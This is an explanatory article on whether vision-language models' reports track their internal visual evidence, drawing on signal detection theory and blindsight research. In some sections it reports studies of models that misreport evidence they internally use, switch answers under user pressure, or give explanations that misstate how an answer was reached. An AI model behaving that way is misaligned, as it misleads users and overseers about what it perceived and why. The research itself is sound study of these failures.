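# Measuring whether a multimodal model's reports about what it sees track its internal perceptual evidence

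## How a model gets from an image to a report, and where it can go wrong

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a road junction and a question about the traffic light, it returns a short report such as "red". Sometimes the report is wrong. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which the light is red and the model answers "green". The answer alone does not show what went wrong. The network may never have registered the red lamp. It may have registered the lamp but based its answer on something else, such as an expectation that moving traffic means a green light. Or the red lamp may have guided the model's other responses, such as advice to brake, and only the statement about colour contradicted it.

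Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with human observers. They separate sensitivity (how well an observer tells a signal from its absence) from the criterion (how much evidence the observer needs before saying yes). With neural networks, unlike with human observers, researchers can also read and change the numbers inside the system.

Errors like the one in the invented scene also occur in measured tests. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a driving model called ORION through simulated junctions where the light stayed either red or green. ORION writes a description of the scene and a driving decision before it plots a path. Within 10 metres of a red light, it named the colour correctly in 54.0% of the steps in which it mentioned the light, and called it green in nearly half. From more than 20 metres away, it mentioned the light less often but always named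 the colour correctly. The lamp looks larger as the car approaches, which might make its colour easier to identify, but it may also move out of the camera's frame. ORION's written answers alone can't show whether that explains the errors.

### From pixels to words

Most VLMs consist of an image encoder, a lightweight adapter and a language decoder (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025, *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*). The image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then mixes information between all the patches, so the list for the patch with the lamp also reflects the pole below it and the cars around it. Developers usually start from an encoder already trained on a large collection of images and text.

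The language model cannot use these lists directly, because it works with lists of a fixed length, one for each word or piece of a word. A projection converts the encoder's output into that format. In LLaVA, an early and simple VLM from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projection was a single matrix of learned weights:

Z = g(X), H = W · Z

X is the image, g the encoder, Z the encoder's output and W the matrix. H is the resulting sequence of visual tokens, each of which represents one patch of the image inside the language model. Newer designs are more elaborate. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of encoder features into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, which preserves some finer detail. One visual token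 can still cover a distant lamp, its dark housing and a piece of sky, and the lamp's colour reaches the language model only if both the encoder and the projection preserve it.

The visual tokens usually enter the language model in front of the question. The model then processes the whole sequence in a stack of layers. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. Each layer updates the hidden states through attention, in which every position gathers information from other positions:

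softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) · V

Each position has a query (a row of Q), which the model compares with the keys (K) of the other positions. The better the match, the more of that position's value (V) the model adds. The number d is the length of a key, and the mask M blocks every position that comes later in the sequence. Liu and colleagues point out that when the image comes first, this mask prevents the visual tokens from drawing on the question, so they are the same whether the user asks about the traffic light or the number of cars. The question and answer positions have to retrieve the visual information they need, so the colour red can be present at the lamp's visual token and never reach the position where the answer forms. Visual tokens can draw on text that comes before the image, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments a suitable prefix improved the visual information on three tasks.

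At the end of the stack, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by an output matrix. The result is one score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(word) = exp(z_word) / Σ exp(z_other), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary

The model picks an entry, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Picking one entry discards a good deal of information. If "green" has a logit of 5.0, "red" has a logit of 4.6 and every other word has a far lower one, the probabilities of "green" and "red" are about 60% and 40%. A model that always picks the most probable word will answer "green", just as it would if the probabilities were 99% and 1%.

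Some recent models have no separate encoder and feed projected image patches straight into the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched families of models with and without an encoder and found that, without one, the early layers of the language model do the encoder's work. If such a model failed to register the lamp, the failure would have to arise in the projection or in the language model itself. Pretrained encoders are still more common.

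Researchers look inside this chain mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the colour of the lamp, from a model's hidden states. An intervention deliberately changes the input or the hidden states to test whether the answer changes too. A successful probe indicates that the hidden states contain the information, but researchers need an intervention to show that the model relies on it.

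"Sees" and "perceives" are shorthand for all this processing. Saying that a VLM sees the lamp means only that information from the lamp reaches its internal states and can affect its output. It implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

### Encoding failures, use failures and misreports

An encoding failure is an error in which the internal states lack the visual evidence needed for the right answer. In the traffic-light case, the hidden states would contain nothing to distinguish the picture from the same picture with a green lamp. The lamp may be too small or blurred, or the encoder may have learned to discard the difference. The model must then answer from the rest of the scene or from its language prior, which is the answer most likely given the text alone, so even a correct "red" would not be based on the lamp's color.

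In a use failure, the evidence is present in the internal states but does not shape the answer. The lamp's visual token encodes "red", but the position where the answer forms gets too little information from that token, or a competing expectation outweighs it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) documents this pattern with pictures of blue bananas. When models answered "yellow", their hidden states encoded "blue" almost as strongly as when they answered correctly.

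Veikherman and colleagues put the division between these two failures in terms of probability. For each image and question, let φ equal 1 if the model's internal states contain enough signal to support the right answer, and 0 if they do not. The share of errors that are use failures is then

μ = P(φ = 1 | the answer is wrong)

and the remaining 1 − μ are encoding failures. Nobody can observe φ directly, so any estimate of μ depends on a probe or some other indirect test. The formula also leaves a distinction out. It asks only whether the evidence is present, and so it counts every error with the evidence inside as the same kind of failure, including errors in which the model uses that evidence elsewhere.

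Those errors are misreports, meaning reports that go against evidence the model demonstrably uses in other responses. For example, the model might call the light green but advise the driver to stop, then change its advice to "go" when an experimenter recolours the lamp. The recolouring is needed to show that the advice depends on the lamp, since advice to stop may only reflect general caution about junctions. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open-source VLMs on driving questions and found that models often gave confident recommendations even when a blank image replaced the scene.

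User pressure is a plausible cause of misreports. A model may answer "red" and then switch to "green" after the user insists on green, although the image has not changed. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examines such reversals in models' written reasoning and final answers, and measures how far a model's description of the image shifts from the one it gives without pressure.

Internal evidence combined with a wrong report is not enough to establish a misreport, however. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, showed four VLMs chest X-rays alongside medical reports that did not match them, and asked whether the image supported or contradicted the report. No model answered "contradicts". Yet a probe could separate matched from mismatched pairs somewhat better than chance, scoring about 0.64 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To check whether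 the models had detected the conflict and withheld it, the researchers took one model and removed the option to call the evidence inconclusive. It still chose "contradicts" for at most 3.0% of the mismatched pairs in any condition, against 1.3% of the matched ones. They concluded that the model had never resolved the conflict. That is plausible because the probe's signal was weak, but they did not test whether the model could recognise such conflicts under any conditions. Similarly, a model with only weak internal evidence of red might answer "green" because it never reached a judgement that it saw red.

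In a fourth case, the model's answer is right but its account of how it got there is wrong. Suppose the model answers "red" and explains that the top lamp is glowing, when the answer came from the queue of stopped cars. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) proposes testing for this by editing the evidence the explanation cites and asking again. If the lamp is now dark, "red" may still be a fair inference from the cars, but the explanation should no longer mention a glowing lamp. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) describes a more obvious error, in which models reach correct answers through reasoning that mentions things absent from the image.

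A model's written reasoning can even agree with its behaviour without producing it. ORION's reasoning matched its driving more closely than the two other models' reasoning matched theirs. Nguyen and colleagues then took a passage that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout another run. The passage shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, and the same words in random order did so in 81.4%, so the effect did not come from the passage's meaning. In Alpamayo v1.5, another driving model, text about a pedestrian shortened the path and text about accelerating lengthened it. The content of Alpamayo's reasoning therefore influenced its driving, although the two agreed less closely than they did in ORION.

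### Why the cause matters

A developer who misdiagnoses the red-light error may repair the wrong component. A better encoder can help with an encoding failure, but it adds little when the visual token already carries "red". Fixing a use failure requires changing how the language model finds visual tokens and weighs them against its expectations. For models that register a problem with the image and answer anyway, Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, suggest changing the alignment training, which shapes the kinds of answer a model gives. This is far from certain to work, since they also report that two attempts with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, failed.

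Some evidence suggests that knowing where an error arises helps in correcting it. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention that text positions give to the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their probe had found the necessary evidence, and 12% of the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but most errors remained even where the evidence was present, and someone must mark the object's location beforehand.

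Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, studied questions that also require outside knowledge, such as which country a building is in. A model can recognise the building without knowing the country, a problem that does not arise when the question is about the colour of a lamp. When they predicted the type of failure from the model's hidden states and applied the matching remedy, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Some of those remedies supply the name or fact the model was missing, so the gain does not come only from correct diagnosis. They caution that their labels record how a model performed on a series of tests and do not prove what caused each error.

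What an error implies about honesty also depends on its cause, and on how one defines honesty. A model with an encoding failure has no internal evidence of a red light to contradict, so its "green" is a mistake, and one could object at most to its confidence. A use failure is harder to classify, because the presence of a signal somewhere in the network does not establish that the model could have answered from it. With a misreport, the model's behaviour elsewhere shows that the evidence was available to it, which makes dishonesty a serious charge. A wrong account of a right answer raises a related concern, because a driver who learns the true colour of the light may still be misled about how far to trust the model at the next junction.

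## Separating what an observer can detect from what it tends to say

Signal detection theory estimates an observer's sensitivity and criterion separately, using a single set of yes-or-no answers. Psychologists developed it for people watching or listening for faint signals. It needs only the answers and a record of what the experimenter presented, so it works equally well for a person, a medical test or a VLM.

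The central idea of signal detection theory goes back to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels slightly different each time a person lifts it, because the nervous system is noisy. As Wixted recounts in *Signal Detection Theory* (2026), Fechner saw that people's errors in comparing two weights reveal how far apart the weights feel. In the 1950s researchers extended this reasoning to tasks with one stimulus at a time. Tanner and Swets's *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954) predicted how people would detect light signals against a uniformly lit background, and reported experiments that supported the theory. Their companion paper, *The human use of information* (1954), found that people tended toward the behaviour that maximises their expected gain. Correct detections also depended on the rate of false alarms, which led Tanner and Swets to question the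 idea of a fixed sensory threshold. David Green and John Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) is the classic book on the theory, and Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman's *Detection Theory*, now in its third edition, is a current textbook.

### Two distributions and a criterion

Suppose an experimenter shows an observer 100 images that contain a lit lamp and 100 that do not, in random order, and asks each time whether there is a lamp. Signal detection theory assumes that each image gives the observer a single number, the strength of the evidence for a lamp. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone looking down a foggy street who combines a faint outline, the sound of footsteps and a trace of perfume into one overall impression that a person is coming.

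This number varies even between images of the same kind. A lamp may be small and dim, a reflection in a window may look like a lamp, and the observer's own processing may add noise. In the standard model, the evidence from images with a lamp follows a normal distribution, and the evidence from images without one follows another with the same spread and a lower mean. The two distributions overlap, so some images without a lamp produce stronger evidence than some images with one.

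The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion. Saying yes to an image with a lamp is a hit, and saying no to it is a miss. Saying yes to an image without a lamp is a false alarm, and saying no to it is a correct rejection. Only the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F need to be reported, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, is used to calculate the distance between the curves from these rates. For a rate p, z(p) is the point below which a share p of the area under a bell curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

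Let the curve for images without a lamp have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, let the curve for images with a lamp have a mean of d′, and place the criterion at k. The rates are then

H = Φ(d′ − k), F = Φ(−k)

Applying z to both sides gives z(H) = d′ − k and z(F) = −k, and therefore

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2 = k − d′/2

The sensitivity d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The criterion c is the distance from the midpoint between the means to the point where the observer starts saying yes. An observer with a negative c says yes on weak evidence, while one with a positive c needs strong evidence. Landy measures the criterion from the mean of the lower curve instead, which gives k in these formulas, so values of c from different papers are comparable only if they share a zero point.

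The analysis doesn't strictly require bell-shaped distributions. Tanner (1961) points out in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data* that it also works for skewed distributions, provided that some order-preserving rescaling of the evidence would make them normal.

Three imaginary observers judge the 200 images:

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | All "yes" answers | Correct answers | d′ | c |
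|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 95 | 60 | 155 | 67.5% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Balanced | 76 | 24 | 100 | 76% | 1.41 | 0 |
| Cautious | 40 | 5 | 45 | 67.5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |

For the eager observer, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is 1.39. All three observers separate the two sets of images about equally well, although the eager observer says yes more than three times as often as the cautious one.

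An experimenter who left out the images without a lamp would score the observers at 95%, 76% and 40%, and might conclude that their eyesight differs enormously. Wixted calls this omission a surprisingly common mistake in the research literature. Similarly, to measure how well the driving model ORION tells red lights from green, we need both its score on nearby red lights and how often it says "red" when the light is green.

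Showing both kinds of image helps, but percent correct still ranks the balanced observer above the other two. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, a common shortcut, has the same problem: it gives the balanced observer 0.52 and the other two 0.35 each. Wixted argues that every such score implies a theory of how the observer decides, even when researchers choose it to avoid theory. Subtracting the rates usually implies that a signal registers either fully or not at all.

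Someone who has to act on the answers needs to know more than the observer's sensitivity. A yes from the cautious observer is right 40 times out of 45 (89%), while a yes from the eager observer is right only 61% of the time. In *Who's afraid of response bias?*, Peters, Ro and Lau (2016) make a related point about research on consciousness. They recommend measures free of response bias but warn that fixating on avoiding criterion effects can also mislead researchers.

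### The best criterion depends on base rates and payoffs

Leaning toward yes or no can be good policy. If lamps are rare, weak evidence for one is probably a false lead, and if missing a lamp is dangerous, it makes sense to say yes on a slight suspicion. Landy derives the best rule from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed evidence is with a lamp and without one. The observer should say yes when this ratio exceeds

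β = [P(no lamp)/P(lamp)] × [(value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm)/(value of a hit − value of a miss)]

In terms of c, the best criterion is

c = ln β/d′

When lamps appear in half the images and both kinds of error are equally bad, β is 1 and the best c is 0, so the balanced observer gets the most answers right. If the errors were still equally bad, the eager observer's criterion would be best when about 79% of the images contained a lamp, and the cautious observer's when about 21% did.

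If only one image in ten contains a lamp, β rises to 9 and the best c for a d′ of 1.4 is about 1.57. An observer who follows this rule misses about four lamps in five and is right 90.9% of the time, hardly better than the 90% they would get by always saying no. If missing a lamp is nine times as bad as a false alarm, this cancels the effect of lamps being rare, and the best c returns to 0. Landy notes that airport baggage screeners and radiologists face this tension because weapons and tumours are rare but missing one can be disastrous.

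People move their criterion when they have a reason to. In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, participants had an average c of −0.13 when the instructions stressed finding targets and 0.73 when the instructions stressed avoiding false alarms, while their d′ stayed similar. But people usually don't move their criterion far enough, a finding researchers call conservatism. Landy describes two proposed explanations. People may work with distorted probabilities, or the noise in their evidence may not follow a bell curve, in which case their criterion could be optimal after all.

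A VLM's language prior can act much like a base rate. Answering "yellow" is reasonable when a picture of a banana is unclear, but it will lower the model's score on a test full of blue bananas, even if the model can tell the two colours apart.

### Forced choice

Another approach changes the task so that the criterion matters less. In a two-alternative forced choice, the experimenter shows two images, side by side or one after the other, and asks which one contains a lamp. Exactly one of them does. Because the observer cannot answer that there is no lamp, the method is also useful with people who deny having seen anything.

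The best strategy is to choose the image with the stronger evidence. The evidence from the image with the lamp has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from the other image has a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. If the two are independent, their difference also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is d′, and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances add up to 2. The observer is right whenever the difference is above zero, so

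P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

For a d′ of 1.4 this is Φ(0.99), or about 84%. All three observers should reach this score, including the two who got only 67.5% right when answering yes or no. It is higher than the balanced observer's 76% because two images provide more information than one, not because the observers perceive each image better.

Tanner describes another advantage of forced choice, which is that it demands less memory. To answer yes or no, an observer has to remember how strong a signal must be to count. In a forced choice, the observer can compare the first image with the second instead. The two methods nevertheless gave the same results in the simplest detection experiments, probably because other memory demands, such as remembering the signal's pitch and timing, hid the difference.

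Forced choice does not remove every bias. Landy notes that people often favour one of the two intervals when the images appear one after the other. If an observer with a d′ of 1.4 chose the second image only when its evidence was at least one standard deviation stronger than the first's, accuracy would fall from 84% to about 78%. Experimenters can detect this preference by placing the lamp equally often in each position and comparing the scores for the two positions. For a VLM, they can swap the images and ask again.

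### The ROC curve and what happens when the assumptions fail

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The three lamp observers lie on almost the same curve, with the cautious one near the lower left and the eager one near the upper right. An observer who can't tell the images apart lies on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. Greater sensitivity moves the curve toward the upper left corner.

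The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with a lamp produces stronger evidence than a randomly chosen image without one. It therefore equals the accuracy of an unbiased observer in the forced-choice task, which is again about 84% here. The measure doesn't assume a particular shape for the distributions, and machine-learning researchers often use it to score classifiers. The probe scores in the chest X-ray tests by Eldagla and colleagues are on the same scale.

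An experimenter can trace the curve by changing the instructions, base rates or payoffs between blocks of trials. A quicker way is to ask for graded answers, from "certainly no lamp" to "certainly a lamp". As Landy explains, a five-point scale yields four points on the curve, because the experimenter can set the cutoff between no and yes in four places.

The curve also shows whether the two distributions have equal spread, as assumed. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation without a lamp divided by the standard deviation with one, so the slope is 1 when the spreads are equal. Unequal spread is likely when lamps vary a lot in size and brightness.

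Unequal spreads in the evidence can make d′ seriously misleading. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 without a lamp, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 with one. An observer with a criterion at 0 has 84% hits and 50% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.0. If the same observer moves the criterion to 2, the rates fall to 50% and 2.3%, and d′ rises to 2.0 even though perception has not changed. Wixted recommends using either the area under the curve or dₐ, which divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. In this example dₐ is 1.26 wherever the criterion lies, but estimating it requires more than one point on the curve.

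The simple formulas also assume that the criterion is constant. If it varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, an observer with a true d′ of 1.4 will appear to have one of about 1.0, so variation in the criterion can be mistaken for poor perception. *Decision noise* (2008) defends signal detection theory by attributing violations of its assumptions that psychologists had found to noise in the criterion, and adds that this noise can hide real shifts in the criterion.

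Some researchers reject the idea of graded evidence. In the threshold model that Landy describes, each image puts the observer into one of two states, "detect" or "no detect", and the observer sometimes gives an answer that contradicts that state. The model predicts an ROC made of two straight lines instead of a smooth curve. Wixted considers graded confidence a challenge for such models, because observers can report how strongly the evidence supports their answer as well as whether it passed a threshold.

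d′ can't be calculated when an observer detects every lamp or never raises a false alarm, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Wixted suggests replacing a rate of 1 with (N − 0.5)/N and a rate of 0 with 0.5/N, where N is the number of images of that kind. Landy describes an alternative by the psychologist Michael Hautus, which adds half a trial to each of the four outcomes whether or not any rate is extreme. The choice of correction seldom matters much, but the number of images does. With Wixted's correction, a perfect hit rate becomes a z of 1.64 with 10 images and 2.58 with 100, so a larger test can raise d′ by almost a full unit without any change in the observer. Wixted advises redesigning the test if extreme rates are common.

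Neither correction makes d′ informative when an observer always gives the same answer. With equal numbers of images of each kind, an observer who never says yes gets the same corrected rate for hits and false alarms, and so a d′ of exactly 0. The correction produces that zero regardless of what the observer could detect. The VLMs that never answered "contradicts" in the chest X-ray tests pose the same problem, so it made sense to retest one of them with fewer options.

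### Does c measure perception or policy?

*Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) argues that it is a mistake to treat d′ (sensitivity) as a measure of perception and c (criterion) as a measure of a policy about what to say. Many researchers have read them that way, as the names suggest. The paper uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with outward-pointing tails looks longer than an equal line with inward-pointing tails.

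Ten simulated observers each judged 1,000 lines as long or short. The lines measured 5 or 7 cm, and the perceived length varied around its mean with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. Outward tails raised that mean by about 13%, and inward tails lowered it by about as much. The observers always answered "long" when the perceived length exceeded 6 cm. Only their perception was biased, yet the tails changed c and not d′. A second simulation, in which the tails shifted the criterion but not perception, gave similar results.

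If outward tails add 0.8 cm, lines of 5 and 7 cm look 5.8 and 7.8 cm long. With a criterion of 6 cm, the long line is on average 1.8 cm above the criterion and the short line 0.2 cm below it. Without the illusion, a criterion of 5.2 cm gives the same distances. In both cases the observer has 93% hits and 43% false alarms, with a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −0.67. The answers alone cannot show whether the lines look longer or the criterion is lower, because they depend only on where the criterion lies relative to the distributions. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* reaches the same conclusion about the after-effects of prolonged viewing, and adds that only a direct measure of the internal state could decide between the two explanations.

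The match is exact only if both lines shift by the same distance. If the tails instead changed every length by 13%, the long line would move further than the short one, and d′ would be 1.88 with outward tails and 1.45 with inward ones. Even so, the eager observer in the lamp example may either see lamp-like glints everywhere or see what the balanced observer sees and say yes to be safe.

Witt and colleagues make an exception for tasks in which the observer detects a signal against its true absence. They argue that a perceptual bias in these tasks moves only the signal distribution, so it changes d′, and any change in c must come from the decision. But c, as usually calculated, also changes when only the signal distribution moves. Suppose brighter lamps raise the mean evidence from 1.4 to 2.0 while the balanced observer's criterion stays 0.7 above the mean for images without a lamp. The false-alarm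 rate remains 24%, hits rise to 90%, and c falls from 0 to −0.3, although the observer's rule is the same. Landy's version of the criterion depends only on false alarms, so it stays at 0.7. It is therefore the safer guide to response policy in such tasks, provided that the experimental change doesn't affect the evidence from images without a lamp.

When two discs move toward each other and cross, a sound at the moment they meet makes people more likely to report that the discs bounced. Philip Grove and colleagues found in 2012 that the sound changed c and not d′, and concluded that it affected people's decisions. Witt and colleagues reply that a sound that made the discs look as if they bounced would also change c and not d′.

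A later study, *Sensitivity and Bias in the Resolution of Stream-Bounce Stimuli*, asked participants to listen for a faint tone while they watched the discs. They mostly reported a bounce when they thought they had heard the tone, whether or not there had been one. The study takes this as support for the decisional account, since no actual sound was needed. That inference is open to doubt because, in signal detection theory, a false alarm occurs when noise produces enough evidence to pass for a signal. Participants may really have had the impression of a tone, and that impression could have changed how the discs looked.

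*Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct attempt to separate perception from policy. The experimenters biased people's judgements of line length in three ways: by adding Müller-Lyer arrowheads, by making long or short lines more common, and by penalising one type of error more heavily. On some trials participants judged whether a line was longer or shorter than a reference line, and on others they reproduced its length. They learned which task to do only after the line had disappeared, so they could not look at it differently for each task.

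All three methods shifted the criterion in the judgement task, with effects of 0.67 standard deviations for the illusion, 0.79 for the base rates and 1.08 for the penalties. In the reproduction task, the illusion had a large effect (1.29), while the base rates and penalties had almost none (0.15 and −0.12). Weak manipulations can't explain these near-zero effects, since the base rates and penalties shifted judgements more than the illusion did.

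This is good evidence that rewards and expectations can change what people say about a line without changing how long it looks. But reproduction may not always measure perception. The penalties applied to the judgements of "long" and "short", so participants had no reason to adjust their reproductions. Someone with a motive to draw lines too long could presumably do so, and the result would look like an illusion. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues also leave open whether the same holds when people detect a faint stimulus rather than compare visible ones.

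They also tested whether response times could show if a bias was perceptual. Their model treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches one of two boundaries. A bias can move the starting point closer to one boundary or tilt the build-up toward it. The illusion mostly tilted the build-up. Base rates and penalties had more effect on the starting point but also tilted the build-up, so the pattern from a single experiment could not show whether a bias was perceptual.

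Other researchers have tried to prevent response habits from biasing the results. *Susceptibility to Ebbinghaus and Müller-Lyer illusions in autistic children* describes a forced-choice design that the vision scientist Michael Morgan and colleagues recommend for this purpose. The design includes a baseline difference, called a roving pedestal, that changes unpredictably from trial to trial, so a habit such as choosing the same option when unsure can't easily be mistaken for an illusion. Witt and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of evidence, including people's actions toward an object and recordings of brain activity. For VLMs, hidden states could provide the direct internal measure that human studies usually lack, once researchers know which states serve as evidence for a lamp and which are already part of choosing the words.

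## People who respond to what they say they did not see

People sometimes deny seeing an object and then answer questions about it correctly. Psychologists have found this in patients with brain damage, in healthy people who were busy with another task, and in people who viewed a picture for a few hundredths of a second. Perception may guide behaviour without awareness, or these people may have been weakly aware of the object but had a strict criterion for reporting that they saw it.

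### Blindsight

Signals from the eyes enter the cortex mainly through the primary visual cortex. People who lose part of this area report seeing nothing in the corresponding part of their visual field. In work published in 1974, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues tested one such patient, DB, by flashing lights in his blind area and asking him to guess where they were. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, DB's eye movements matched the position of the light only weakly, but he pointed to it well. He could also tell an X from an O well above chance. Weiskrantz named the condition blindsight.

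The most closely studied patient is GY. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) reviews his case at length. GY lost almost all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight. He said he had lost all the vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp posts. In a standard eye test, he denied seeing bright spots nearly everywhere on that side. Yet in some experiments he could tell almost without error which way something was moving.

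The eye test requires a yes or a no, while most experiments that reveal blindsight force a choice between alternatives. That difference alone could produce a large gap between what people report seeing and how well they choose. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 2 and a very cautious criterion (c = 2). This observer reports only 16% of the spots when asked whether one is there, and almost never raises a false alarm, so a doctor would find them nearly blind. Yet the same observer can tell which of two intervals contained the spot 92% of the time. Evidence too weak for a yes can also favour one feature over another, such as a horizontal line over a vertical one.

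A person's report that they saw nothing is therefore weak evidence that they perceived nothing. Correct guesses after such a denial are equally weak evidence that the person lacked conscious access to the information. Both inferences require measuring the person's criterion. Philosophers and psychologists call this the problem of the criterion, and Phillips and Block discuss it in a published debate about unconscious perception.

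Azzopardi and Cowey measured GY's criterion in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (1997). They showed him the same stimulus in a yes-or-no task and a forced-choice task, and calculated his sensitivity in each with a method that removes response bias. They also tested people with normal vision on stimuli they could barely see. These people were equally sensitive in both tasks, once the calculation allowed for the advantage of having two intervals to compare. GY was significantly more sensitive in the forced-choice task, which a cautious but steady criterion can't explain.

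A year later, Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, compared static and moving targets. GY's c was about 2 when he answered yes or no and close to 0 in the forced choice. It was also close to 0 when he had to say yes if he saw something and otherwise guess. He could therefore relax his criterion when told to guess. The change in criterion explained the whole difference between his denials and his correct choices for moving targets, but for static targets his sensitivity still differed between the tasks.

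Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two macaques after removing the primary visual cortex on one side. In a forced-choice task, where a target always appeared in one of two places, the monkeys looked at the correct place in 93.8% and 92.4% of trials. In a yes-or-no task, most trials had no target, and the monkeys had to keep their eyes still when none appeared. When a target did appear, they looked at it correctly in only 50.6% and 58.3% of trials, although their forced-choice scores predicted more than 80%. They showed no such shortfall with faint targets on the unaffected side.

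Rare targets give an animal a reason to stay still, so Yoshida and Isa also varied how often targets appeared and plotted ROC curves. Sensitivity was still lower in the yes-or-no task. When targets appeared in half the trials, the monkeys leaned toward "yes", the opposite of GY's bias, though the evidence for this was weak in one monkey. Excessive caution is therefore unlikely to explain the monkeys' lower sensitivity in the yes-or-no task.

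### Is blindsight weak conscious vision?

Phillips argues that GY has conscious experiences in his blind field, but that they are so degraded and so unlike ordinary sight that he doesn't acknowledge them as seeing. The results with moving targets fit this well. For static targets, Phillips adopts a later suggestion by Azzopardi and Cowey that GY's criterion was unstable. This would lower his apparent d′ in the yes-or-no task but hardly affect the forced choice. Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's answers depended on earlier trials in a way that fits this explanation.

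The philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau disagree in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021). They rely heavily on an experiment by Persaud and colleagues that used weaker stimuli in GY's normal field, so that he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness in 43% of trials on the normal side and 3% on the blind side. Phillips had already argued that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. A colour-blind person can read a traffic light from the position of the lamp, and someone who can't recognise shapes can read it from the colour. Both may answer perfectly despite having very different experiences. If GY's experiences differ between the two sides, he may well apply a stricter criterion on one of them.

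GY also bet money on his answers, and he placed high bets just as often on the blind side. Michel and Lau ask why a cautious criterion would affect what he said about awareness but not what he was willing to bet. The challenge is fair, but they also say GY knew in general that he performed well on that side, which could have supported his bets whatever he experienced. Phillips would find it harder to explain why the bets followed GY's accuracy less closely on the blind side, where GY seemed to know that he was often right but not on which trials.

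In another experiment, GY had to choose the place where a striped pattern did *not* appear. When the pattern had high contrast and fell in his blind field, he wrongly chose its location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was trying to find it (64%). Persaud and Cowey concluded that his information about the location was unconscious, since otherwise he would have used it to avoid the pattern. Phillips replies that GY may have picked the location with the stronger signal unless he thought he saw the pattern, in which case he switched. If his criterion for "seeing" was very strict, he would hardly ever have switched. Phillips also finds it puzzling that unconscious information could guide a slow, voluntary choice of one location but not of the other.

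The wording of the question also matters a lot. Stoerig and Barth found that GY's blind field nearly disappeared when he reported whether he was "aware" of a spot instead of whether he had "seen" it. Phillips takes this as a sign of weak conscious experience. Michel and Lau suggest instead that patients learn to recognise side effects of a stimulus, such as their own eye movements, and so know that something appeared without consciously knowing what.

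Michel and Lau make a similar objection to Phillips's use of *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016), a study of another patient, SL. Phillips cites it as evidence that patients report awareness when they have a suitable scale. Michel and Lau point out that SL reported awareness more than half the time while performing at chance in four of five tasks, so whatever SL was reporting can't have helped much in identifying the stimuli.

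The deepest disagreement is about whether the criterion determines what a person experiences or only what they report. Michel and Lau propose a perceptual criterion, a level of brain activity below which there is no experience, separate from the response criterion that a person sets for saying yes. They note that neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but we don't see a faint elephant each time. Damage to the visual cortex might have left GY with a perceptual criterion so high that he experiences nothing, even though activity below it can guide a choice. An instruction to guess would lower only his response criterion. With no experience to base it on, that criterion might shift over time, which would explain why it was unstable for static targets but not for moving ones, which GY sometimes experienced.

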